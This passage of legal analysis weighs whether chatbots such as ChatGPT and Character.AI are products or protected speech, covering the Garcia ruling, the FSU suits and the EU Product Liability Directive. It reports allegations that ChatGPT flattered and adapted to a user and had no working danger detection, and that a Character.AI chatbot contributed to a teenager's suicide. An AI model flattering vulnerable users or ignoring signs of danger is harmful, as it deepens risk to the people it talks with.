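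OpenAI told the court in the Tumbler Ridge cases that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a static, tangible product. Joshi's lawyers reply that OpenAI calls it a product on its own website, advertises it to the public and distributes identical copies through app stores. They also complain that ChatGPT adapted to Ikner. Both claims can be true, since the same program gives different answers to different people, though the complaint makes their emphasis on identical copies a little awkward.

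The plaintiffs' most useful precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), another Florida case. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company replied that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit on that basis, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it.

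Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The free-speech organisation FIRE thinks she examined the question only superficially. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Conway's ruling came early in the case and does not bind the judge in the FSU suits, who sits in a different federal district. The parties in her case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

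Conway's distinction would divide Joshi's case. Her complaint about the facts ChatGPT supplied is about ideas, like those in the book on mushrooms. Her complaint that ChatGPT had no working system for noticing danger is about the app, and a court could treat that lack like a missing brake light on a car. The alleged flattery is hardest to classify because it reached Ikner only as words, but a plaintiff can call it a design fault if OpenAI's training made ChatGPT flatter users in general.

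The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of this question for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume one, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker also cannot reduce its liability to the victim because someone else's act contributed to the harm, so a gunman's guilt would not by itself protect the developer of a defective chatbot.

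But according to the directive's preamble, information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. A European court would therefore have to distinguish between an app and its output, much as Conway did. It would also have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a chatbot, because this is the directive's test for a defect.
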